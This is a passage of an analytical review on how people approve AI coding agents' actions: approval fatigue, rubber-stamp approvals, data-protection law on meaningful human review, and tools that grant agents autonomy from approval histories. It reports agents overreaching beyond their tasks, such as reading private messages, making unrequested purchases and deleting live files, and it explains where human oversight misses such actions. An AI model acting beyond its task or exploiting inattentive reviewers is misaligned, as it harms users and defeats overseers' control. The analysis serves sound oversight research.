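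Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people do this, skimming the rest is a sensible use of limited attention, but it is odd that so few of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command. One possible explanation is that a reviewer has to notice that a request is risky before deciding to read it closely, so someone who has stopped taking in the text can sincerely intend to check every deletion and still miss one. The testers may also have been less careful than these practitioners, who were describing their own work.

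A second survey also found that developers were more cautious about some sensitive actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was highest for access to the internet and connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

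General carelessness doesn't seem to explain why developers approve actions without close review. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 61% of this group often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People can review the finished code carefully while paying little attention to the commands an agent runs along the way, even though those commands may leak a password or delete a folder without leaving a trace in the code.

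Developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely either. Of those aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so something else about these developers probably explains the gap. But the result gives little reason to think that warning people about dangerous agents is enough to make them check.

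People without a programming background also approve actions they shouldn't. In Yan's experiment, 148 overreaching actions went through in the group that set standing rules, and a person had approved 133 of them.

### A different kind of oversight, or less of it

Experienced users may have good reasons for approving more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

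Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a fall in the number of careful approvals would not be alarming, because users would be monitoring the agent instead.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest version of the fatigue account, in which people just stop paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they are catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the main reasons, although some corrections may have had that effect. Wu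 and colleagues found more safety-related interventions when they asked developers directly. In their study, 51% had stepped in because the agent changed more than they requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Interruptions would also probably rise if users merely turned off the prompts, because they could no longer stop an unwanted action by rejecting it and would have to interrupt instead. Rejections and interruptions would have to be added to show whether total intervention rose or fell, and Anthropic's figures by experience level include only interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That isn't necessarily a problem, since most turns last under a minute and probably contain nothing worth stopping.

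Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving every action. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The data covered only people who had signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

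Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant agents the most autonomy take more precautions elsewhere, as one might expect if experienced users were replacing approval with another form of oversight. Developers who gave agents more freedom in a given kind of work tended to approve actions without close review more often (in 48 of 77 comparisons), and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, but 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is roughly what Anthropic describes. That figure doesn't show whether they notice the right things while watching.

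*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over several months in a related activity, reviewing *pull requests*, which are sets of finished code changes that someone must accept before they enter a project. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

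In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' pull requests also did not get noticeably smaller. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the data better than well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments.

That argument is not very convincing. If the code improved, reviewers would leave fewer comments and approve more of it even if they read every line as closely as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents were updated during the period. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time was probably spent waiting. The study does show that people's responses to agents change with experience, and that the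 change for finished code is far too small to produce a 97% approval rate.

Anthropic could use seeded tests with real users to distinguish a change of strategy from fatigue. It could show the same people an imitation of a dangerous action around their tenth session and again around their seven-hundredth. If they still used prompts, Anthropic would record whether they rejected the action. If they had turned prompts off, the imitation would appear in the running log, and Anthropic would record whether they interrupted before a real action of that kind would have finished.

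If experienced users have found a better way to oversee agents, they should stop at least as many of these actions by watching as they once did by answering prompts. If they are tired of checking, they should stop fewer, and interrupt mostly when the agent is slow or irritating. Both may well be true of some people, who watch closely whether the code works but ignore the commands. A test of this would need a strict time limit, because the agent that followed folder links into a developer's live files deleted them in less than two minutes.

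## When an approval is only a rubber stamp

A *rubber stamp* is an approval that the reviewer would have given even if the action had been harmful. An approval can be a rubber stamp even if the reviewer put effort into it or the outcome was good. For example, a developer who approves a harmless command without reading it has made the right decision, but would also have approved a harmful one.

Applying the definition means imagining a harmful action in place of the real one, and the result can depend on which harmful action is imagined. A reviewer who approves `rm -rf build` might have caught a command that wipes the whole disk but missed `rm -rf builds`, where `builds` is a folder of released versions. Rubber-stamping is therefore a matter of degree. An approval is closer to a rubber stamp the larger the share of plausible harmful alternatives the reviewer would also have approved. Averaged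 over many prompts, that share is roughly the reviewer's miss rate, 1 − d. If a reviewer's detection rate is 5%, about 95 in 100 of their approvals are rubber stamps.

### Four hard cases

An expert approves `git status`, which only lists changed files, in one second. That approval is a real review if the expert would have stopped at `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work. But experts have also seen the most prompts, so they may approve a familiar-looking one out of habit, without reading the command. That would be a rubber stamp, and an observer couldn't tell it from a real review.

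A beginner spends a minute checking `find . -name "*.log" -delete`, which deletes the log files in a folder, and approves it. The command `find . -delete -name "*.log"` has the same words but deletes everything in the folder, because `find` works through its conditions from left to right. If the beginner would have approved either command, their approval is a rubber stamp, even though they made a sincere effort to check. More time wouldn't help, but a plain statement of what the command will delete might. Rejecting everything they don't understand would stop the harmful command, but it would also stop a lot of useful work.

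An operator on a night shift sees that an agent is about to restart the wrong server. Only a manager may refuse the request, the manager can't be reached, and the operator has been told to keep the queue moving, so the operator approves. This approval is a rubber stamp too. The detection rate counts rejections, so an operator who notices every danger but can't refuse any requests has a detection rate of zero. The approval is also logged under the name of someone who had no real power over what happened.

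Finally, a user may skim every prompt because the agent is working in a disposable, isolated copy of a project. This is often sensible, but the protection comes from the isolation, and the approvals add almost nothing. Because they are rubber stamps, they are poor evidence that the same commands are safe on the original. Skimming is also risky if one of the prompts is a request to copy the results out of the isolated copy.

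### Safe, requested or merely acceptable

Even an attentive approval may mean "this is safe", "this is what I asked for" or "I don't mind". When an agent is arranging a trip, sending a passport number to the airline may be what the user asked for but still carry some risk. Checking the weather is safe, but the user didn't ask for it. An airport lounge pass costs money and wasn't part of the request, but the user may be happy to have it.

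A prompt with one "yes" button records three kinds of approval in the same way, although they have different implications for later actions. If the person meant that the command is safe, that judgement may well hold the next time the same command appears in the same setting. If they meant "this is what I asked for", the approval applies only to the current task. If they meant "I don't mind", the approval can depend on the price, their mood or who is paying.

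Yan separated two of these meanings in the August 2026 experiment with people from outside the software industry. Yan labelled each action by whether the assigned task required it, and separately asked participants whether they would want an assistant to take such actions automatically, ask first or never take them. The 113 participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

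In one group, 34 people answered a prompt for every action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the 40%. Sessions in the study averaged about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, and people in this group spent about eight seconds on each decision. Yan also arranged the actions so that the overreaching ones did not cluster at the end.

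A second group of 44 people had a model that handled some actions automatically and sent the rest to them. A third group, of 35, wrote standing rules first and saw a prompt only where their own rule was "ask". The approval rates for the seven overreaching actions were:

| Overreaching action | Person reviewed every action | Model filtered first | Person had written an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
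| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

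At most about a fifth of the 34 people in the first group can have been rubber-stamping when the public post came up, because anyone who was approving everything would have approved it and only 7 did. Most of the 30 who approved the phone call were capable of saying no, and their approval probably meant "I don't mind", since little is at stake in a call to confirm a flight.

The approvals for reading private messages are harder to interpret. Some people may have been content to let the assistant look. Others may not have noticed that the request went beyond the task, because the prompt described the action plainly without indicating whether the user had asked for it. Nobody's real messages or money were at stake, which made it easy not to mind. For these reasons, the 40% isn't comparable with the share of clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved. Yan measured departures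 from the task, some of which a person can reasonably welcome.

The model in the second group correctly sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people then approved nearly half of them. Participants knew that the assistant would refer uncertain cases to them, yet they were no stricter than the people who reviewed everything.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The third group's result surprised Yan, who had thought standing rules were an appealing answer to repeated prompts. Each of the 35 people set one rule for each of the four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four.

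These people faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 became prompts, and people rejected 66 and approved 133. Those approvals account for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Selection can't explain the whole difference between the groups. Anyone who had written "never" saw no prompt, which may have left a more permissive group answering and raised the 67% approval rate in the table. But even if the automatic blocks count as refusals, 60% of the overreach in this group still ran, against 40% in the group that reviewed everything. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points, with a margin of about 12 either way. The smaller gap between the third group and the second was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

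Approval fatigue would predict the opposite, since the rule-writers saw about 11 prompts each and the people who reviewed everything saw 18. Perhaps someone who has just chosen "ask me first" feels that the precaution is already in place and relaxes when the question comes. Yan did not collect people's reasons, so this is a guess. Yan concludes that "ask" decides nothing, although it looks like a cautious middle option. In this experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking any required action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

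Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, the assistant proposed something that a person who wrote an "ask" rule had said before the task it should never do. The person approved it in 24 of them. This could be rubber-stamping, or they may have changed their minds once an abstract question about "an optional add-on" had become a $25 lounge pass.

The participants' own impressions would not have revealed any problem. All three groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between them, even though the rule-writers let through the most overreach.

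### Signs in the log

Most companies can't run an experiment on every reviewer, but they can record when each prompt appeared, what it contained and when the reviewer answered. A few patterns in these records suggest rubber-stamping.

*Review time that does not grow with complexity* is probably the most useful sign. People read roughly four words a second, so a reviewer who spends two seconds on a three-word command and the same on a sixty-word script can't have read the whole script at the prompt. But they may have read it earlier, in the agent's plan or as it scrolled past, or written it themselves. Long review times are even less informative, because they can include time the reviewer spent away from the screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who took longer approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also had better information, which could explain both differences.

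*Falling disagreement* is another sign, although rejections can also fall because the agent has improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer correctly rejects 40 of 1,000 prompts in March and 8 of 1,000 in August. In March the agent proposed 50 harmful actions and 10 of them ran. If the agent has improved and the reviewer still catches 80%, it proposed 10 in August and 2 ran. If the agent is no better and the reviewer has stopped checking, it again proposed 50, and 42 ran. The log shows the same fall in rejections in both cases.

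Contradictions are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping. A user who approves a deletion and a minute later asks the agent why the folder is gone probably did not take in the prompt. The same goes for a reviewer who rejects a command on Monday and approves an identical one on Tuesday in the same circumstances. But the user may have been misled by a poor description, and the reviewer may have learned something overnight.

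None of these signs proves that an approval was a rubber stamp, because the definition concerns an action the reviewer never saw. Observing that directly requires a seeded test. The signs are useful for deciding whom to test first, but less so once reviewers know that a manager is watching for them, since anyone can wait ten seconds before clicking "yes".

### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment and flagged combinations that Cigna did not accept. According to former employees, doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

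The program was recommending refusals here, so the harmful action is a wrongful refusal to pay. The average doesn't describe how long anybody looked at a single claim. A doctor who spends one minute on a list of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim, and could have scanned the list for something odd. But the list would not have shown a reason to pay that appeared only in the patient's file. If the former employees are right, the doctors would have signed such a wrongful refusal as readily as a correct one, which makes the signature a rubber stamp.

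Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. That timing may reduce the harm of a wrongful refusal, though the patient may still receive a bill. It doesn't show whether the doctor's signature depended on the claim. A better defence would be that the list of accepted combinations was medically sound. Most of the refusals could then have been correct, but the people who drew up the list would have done the reviewing, and the doctors' signatures would have added nothing.

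### Where the law draws the line

Data protection law has had to distinguish real human review from rubber-stamping because different rules apply to decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Coding agents rarely make such decisions, but agents that screen job applicants or suspend customers' accounts do.

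A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who agrees with everything. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites the 2017 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". If the review is only a token, the company can automate the decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's test is close to the counterfactual definition because it depends on how much the score determines the outcome, not on whether a person was present.

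In the largest recent penalty, the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million for suspending drivers' accounts automatically, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026. Because the regulator found these decisions to be fully automated, the case does little to clarify how thin a human review can be and still count. Uber has appealed.

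Since February 5, 2026, the UK has had its own version, which permits most significant automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the phrase in draft guidance that it updated in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

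- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria sort the hard cases fairly well. The expert who takes one second could meet all of them, while the beginner lacks the training and the night operator lacks the authority. A doctor who signs a batch of refusals unread would fail the last criterion. The reviewer must also meet the criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a company's reviewer carefully examines one decision in ten, the other nine count as automated under the draft, even though that company may catch more errors than one whose reviewer glances at all ten.

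The ICO has been less definite about reviewers who nearly always agree with the system. In 2019 it said that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation, but the five criteria in its 2026 draft do not include a rate of agreement. A fixed limit on agreement would make little sense, since a good reviewer of an accurate system should agree with it most of the time. But a company whose reviewers agree 99% of the time still has to work out how to show that they are actually reviewing the recommendations. The draft tells organisations to record how the person was involved, which would be more informative than recording only "approved".

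According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO holds that organisations using agents must assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. Suppose an agent collects information about job applicants, ranks them and writes the rejection letters, and a person approves only the sending of the letters. That person may read each letter closely and still have no say in who is rejected. The ICO's position is provisional. It opened a call for evidence in October 2026, and Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, wrote in November that it would publish guidance based on the responses in spring 2027.

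*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

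Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed it. It was due to take effect for high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amending law came into force six days earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most coding agents and personal assistants unless someone puts them to a high-risk use.

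Article 14 also doesn't require the test that the counterfactual definition calls for. A provider can supply clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseer may still approve nearly every harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person could realistically do it at each decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) proposes that US public agencies test whether their staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. Such a test would measure how often staff catch failures, whereas requiring that a person be able to refuse only guarantees that they could catch some.

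## The argument from repeated approvals to autonomy

A developer who has approved `npm test` 200 times without regretting it has some reason to think that the next prompt is a waste of time. Several products and research prototypes act on this thought: once people have approved a kind of action often enough, the agent takes it without asking. In its strongest form, the argument for doing this has four premises:

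1. Each approval records the reviewer's judgement that the action was acceptable.
2. The reviewer would have rejected most harmful actions, so a long run of approvals means that few of the actions were harmful.
3. The actions in the class are alike in risk, so approvals of some are evidence about the rest.
4. Future actions that run without review will resemble the past actions that people reviewed.

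If all four are true, the agent can take actions of this class without approval at a tolerable risk.

The argument allows for an imperfect reviewer and an agent that sometimes errs, since a failed test run usually does little harm. But it needs all of its premises, and each is open to doubt. A rubber-stamped approval doesn't reflect a judgement about the action. A reviewer with a low detection rate can approve a long run of actions that includes harmful ones. `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently assigns to that name, so the same command can do different things at different times. The agent may also later read a kind of malicious web page that it never encountered while someone was checking its actions.

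The argument is still appealing, because the record of approvals takes no extra work to collect and reflects one person's standards in one project. A company that writes permission rules for everybody can't know that a particular developer is relaxed about test files but strict about the database.

Needless prompts also use up attention that other prompts need. Suppose that 150 of the 200 prompts a developer sees each day are for tests that never do harm, and that 2 of the other 50 are for harmful actions. Removing the test prompts raises the share of harmful requests from 1% to 4%. Detection should then improve, because the developer has fewer prompts to habituate to and the harmful ones are less rare.

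### How a coding agent can learn when to ask

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, May 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that asks for approval more or less often depending on the developer's earlier answers. The researchers had surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

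When the model behind Hedwig proposes an action, ordinary software outside the model decides what happens to it:

1. The software checks *hard constraints*, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". Learning can't override these.
2. It describes the action with 13 numbers, called features. They include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, how risky that type of change is, how often the developer has approved and denied similar actions, and how confident the model claims to be.
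3. A *logistic regression*, a simple statistical model, combines the features into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Above 0.90, the action runs silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs and appears in a summary that the developer can inspect afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.
5. The developer's answer adjusts the regression for next time.

A logistic regression calculates its score like this:

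score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

The x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. After each answer, the usual update adds η × (y − score) × x to each weight, where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η is a small step size. If the score was 0.6 and the developer approves, y − score is 0.4, and similar actions will score slightly higher next time. If the developer denies the action, y − score is −0.6, and those scores will fall by a larger amount.

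The designers set the initial weights based on their assumptions, and Hedwig saves the weights separately for each project. For example, five approvals of changes to a utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. Once a developer has approved at least 90% of all actions, Hedwig treats this as a preference for fewer check-ins and lets low-risk plans proceed without asking, unless they involve something such as security-sensitive files. The developer can revoke a learned permission for one topic and keep the rest. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts on average, so they would exceed the 90% threshold if they answered Hedwig the same way.

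The middle band can let through actions that the developer would probably reject. A logistic regression trained on approvals and denials estimates the probability of approval, so if the estimate is accurate, the developer would reject an action with a score of 0.25 three times out of four. Hedwig still runs the action unless another of its checks stops it. That may be fine for an edit the developer can undo, but Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account.

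Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig, without real developers, on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained it on 20 invented decisions, replayed three times, from one of two imaginary developers. The "cautious" one rejected every change to interfaces, data models and settings, and the "permissive" one approved 19 of 20 actions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations needed a check-in under each developer's rules. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with those rules as instructions.

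| | Check-ins for the cautious developer (4 needed) | Check-ins for the permissive developer (none needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6, including all 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2, both needed | 0 |

Hedwig responded to the record, but the number of check-ins differed by only two between the two developers, and Shukla and colleagues ran each condition only once. They also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which appear whatever the developer prefers. They describe the evaluation as illustrative, which seems right.

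The test also has little bearing on safety. The judge decided whether each check-in suited the developer's wishes, and all 11 operations were routine edits, so the test did not show whether Hedwig would let a harmful action through. It also did not include a developer who approves without reading, who could easily match the permissive developer's record of 19 approvals in 20. Hedwig collects some information on how carefully developers review changes, but the test did not examine whether this is enough to distinguish these two kinds of developer.

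The learned weights are another reason for caution. For all three imaginary developers whose weights the researchers published, training made Hedwig rely more on the model's own stated confidence, with the largest increase for the permissive developer. The weight on risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards a check-in for the permissive one, which is the reverse of what their decisions should have taught Hedwig. A misprinted sign or the small number of decisions (15 per developer) could explain this, but either way the published weights are poor evidence that Hedwig learned what its designers intended.

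### Adding other people's choices to the record

Hedwig needs a history with each developer. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), also use other people's decisions, for agents that pass personal data to tools such as a travel-booking service. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed 203 developers.) Wu and Yang's team recruited 205 people in the United States to answer questions as if training a future personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, participants could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this might happen.

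The resulting predictor combines two methods. *Collaborative filtering*, which is common in film recommendations, finds people who made similar choices and uses their decisions to predict this user's. A language model receives those predictions along with the user's past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. It predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence level. Wu and colleagues found that its predictions matched 85.1% of users' decisions overall, and 94.4% for the quarter of requests with the highest confidence levels.

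Users' earlier choices clearly helped predict their later ones. People chose "allow" in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data, so a rule that always answered "allow" would have matched 69% of them. Without any of the user's own history, the predictor did no better (66.9%), but with past decisions from just one to four queries it reached 77.7%.

But the 7,563 decisions include only the answers "always" and "never". On average, participants gave those answers to 44.5% of the requests for data that a task needed. For the rest, they told the assistant to ask again next time. So participants declined to set a standing rule in more than half of these cases, and the accuracy figures don't cover those cases.

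Accuracy also varied with the type of data. The predictor was right every time about hobbies and interests but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. In most of its mistakes about payment details, it withheld something the user would have shared, which is inconvenient but safer than sharing something against the user's wishes.

### Rules that products save and suggest

Current products mostly use something much simpler than a trained predictor. Claude Code saves a rule after a single "don't ask again" answer, without requiring any earlier approvals. Anthropic offers this answer only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, and a general rule for the file-search command `find` doesn't cover searches that delete what they find.

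Claude Code can also suggest rules from past use. In April 2026, Anthropic added a command, now called `/fewer-permission-prompts`, that searches saved transcripts for common read-only actions. It then adds a list of them to the project's allow rules, according to Anthropic's *Commands*. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* explains that the feature scans up to 50 recent sessions and counts how often each command occurs. These counts aren't quite a record of approvals, since a command may have run without a prompt. The new rules' safety depends mainly on the read-only filter, which concerns what a command does and would be just as sound if the user had never approved anything.

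During an approval request, OpenAI's coding agent Codex may propose a rule that would allow every command beginning with the same words. OpenAI's *Rules* advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. Reviewing a rule is harder than reviewing a command, because the user has to think of everything else the rule would allow. The suggestion also arrives while the agent is waiting, when a hurried user has the most to gain from accepting it.

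Some proposals set a stricter standard for the record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each action class and cites one practitioner's starting threshold of about 95% *unmodified* approvals, in which the reviewer changed nothing. A reviewer might approve every database query but only after correcting its dates, which would give an approval rate of 100% and an unmodified rate of zero. The same work holds that for some actions even a clean record can't justify autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows that still requires approval for every submission. Letting the agent resubmit repaired jobs unattended would first require evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

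### Predicting approval and predicting safety

Systems that learn from approvals predict what a person will approve, which can differ a great deal from what is safe. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the user's choice, but users often shared too much. 97% of them shared unneeded data at least once. When participants mistakenly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. An assistant trained on these choices would learn to overshare, and its measured accuracy would improve as it did so.

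Anthropic's experiment, in which 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command, shows how far approval and safety can diverge. Compare three ways of deciding about the same commands:

| | Agreement with the testers | Dangerous commands that would run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of the testers | 100% | 910 |
| Approve everything | 86% | 1,053 |
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 23% | 116 |

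The automated reviewer is by far the safest option, but it agrees with people least often, by a wide margin. Approving everything scores about as well as the data-sharing predictor did on its very different task. On ordinary prompts the automated reviewer would agree with people much more often, because most prompts are harmless. But that makes the problem easier to overlook, because if 1% of actions are harmful, a predictor can be wrong about all of them and still look 99% accurate.

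More data would not help, because even a perfect predictor of a careless reviewer would reproduce the carelessness. A realistic predictor can do worse. Suppose a reviewer rejects 14% of dangerous commands, in no pattern that the predictor's features capture. The most likely answer to any given command is then "approve", so a system that always acts on the most likely answer approves them all, including the dangerous ones the reviewer would have rejected.

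Approval is the right thing to predict when only the user's own preference matters. If a user is happy to share their music history with a film website, that largely settles whether the assistant may share it. But approval is a poor guide to whether an agent should act when the user may not see the danger, or when the harm falls on someone else, such as a colleague whose work is on the branch the agent would delete.

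### When the record reflects fatigue

Salerno and colleagues warn that systems like Hedwig, which learn from past decisions, should not treat repeated approval by itself as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. In their survey, 31.8% of practitioners said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times. This evidence can't establish what share of approvals comes from fatigue, but it suggests that approvals become less informative as they accumulate. By the fiftieth prompt, Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. In a session with 500 approvals, 450 come after that point, so most of the approvals that make the record look convincing were given when the reviewer was least attentive.

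A designer can reply that autonomy needn't depend on approvals alone. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that gains autonomy one skill at a time. For each batch of outputs, the system calculates the *correction rate*, the share that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a level only if this rate is below a set limit, the rate is lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person authorises the move. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate could mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement, periodically inserting seeded tests, and automatically withdrawing autonomy if quality declines.

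Seeded tests are a good safeguard because they directly measure whether reviewers catch errors. Without them, the promotion rule is unusually vulnerable to fatigue, because it requires corrections to fall and a tiring reviewer makes fewer of them. An agent that never needed a correction would fail to meet the rule, since its correction rate can't drop below zero. Automatic withdrawal of autonomy is also less protective than it sounds, because the correction rate can rise only if somebody is still checking the outputs. The design does have a separate trigger for unfamiliar inputs. Weber and Taneja's pilot used a model to grade the quality of the agent's writing, and did not test whether any of these safeguards would expose an inattentive reviewer.

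A designer could also point out that the realistic alternative to Hedwig is often no review at all. Many Claude Code users already bypass permission checks, and Hedwig is probably safer than that because it keeps its hard constraints and still asks about some risky changes. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the record of approvals. A fixed rule that allowed the same low-risk actions from the first day would have the same advantage over bypassing the checks.

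### Two conclusions from one approval rate

A high approval rate may mean that the actions are safe, in which case a company can remove the check, or that the reviewers aren't reading, in which case it should replace the check with one that works. The following invented figures are for 1,000 prompts, assuming that nobody rejects a harmless action.

| | 10 harmful actions | 100 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
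| **Reviewer detects 90%** | 99.1% approved; 1 harmful action runs | 91.0% approved; 10 harmful actions run |
| **Reviewer detects 10%** | 99.9% approved; 9 harmful actions run | 99.0% approved; 90 harmful actions run |

A careful reviewer of the safer agent approves almost the same share of prompts as a careless reviewer of the more dangerous one. An approval rate of 99% rules out only the combination of a dangerous agent and a careful reviewer. The agent may be fairly safe, the reviewer may not be reading the prompts, or both.

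With the safer agent and the careful reviewer, removing the check would raise the number of harmful actions from 1 to 10. That might be acceptable for broken test files but not for deleted databases. With the dangerous agent and the careless reviewer, removing the check would raise the number from 90 to 100. A company that removed it might notice little difference and conclude that the actions had been safe. Replacing the careless reviewer with one that catches 89% of harmful actions would cut the number from 90 to 11.

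In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default in place of human approval. The 97% approval rate alone would not have justified this any more than it would have justified removing the check. The experiment with testers supported the decision much better, because it measured how many dangerous commands people caught. Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a customer, the automated reviewer had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. That figure includes any false alarms, but if most of the blocks were correct, some of the agent's actions were unsafe.

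In the same product, some past approvals still give the agent autonomy. Allow rules continue to apply in auto mode, and an action that matches one skips the automated reviewer. Anthropic suspends the broadest rules, such as those that allow any Python program, because they would let almost anything through. Narrower rules remain in force, so a rule that a tired user saved months ago can let a command run without review by either the user or the automated reviewer.

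## How much a run of approvals can prove

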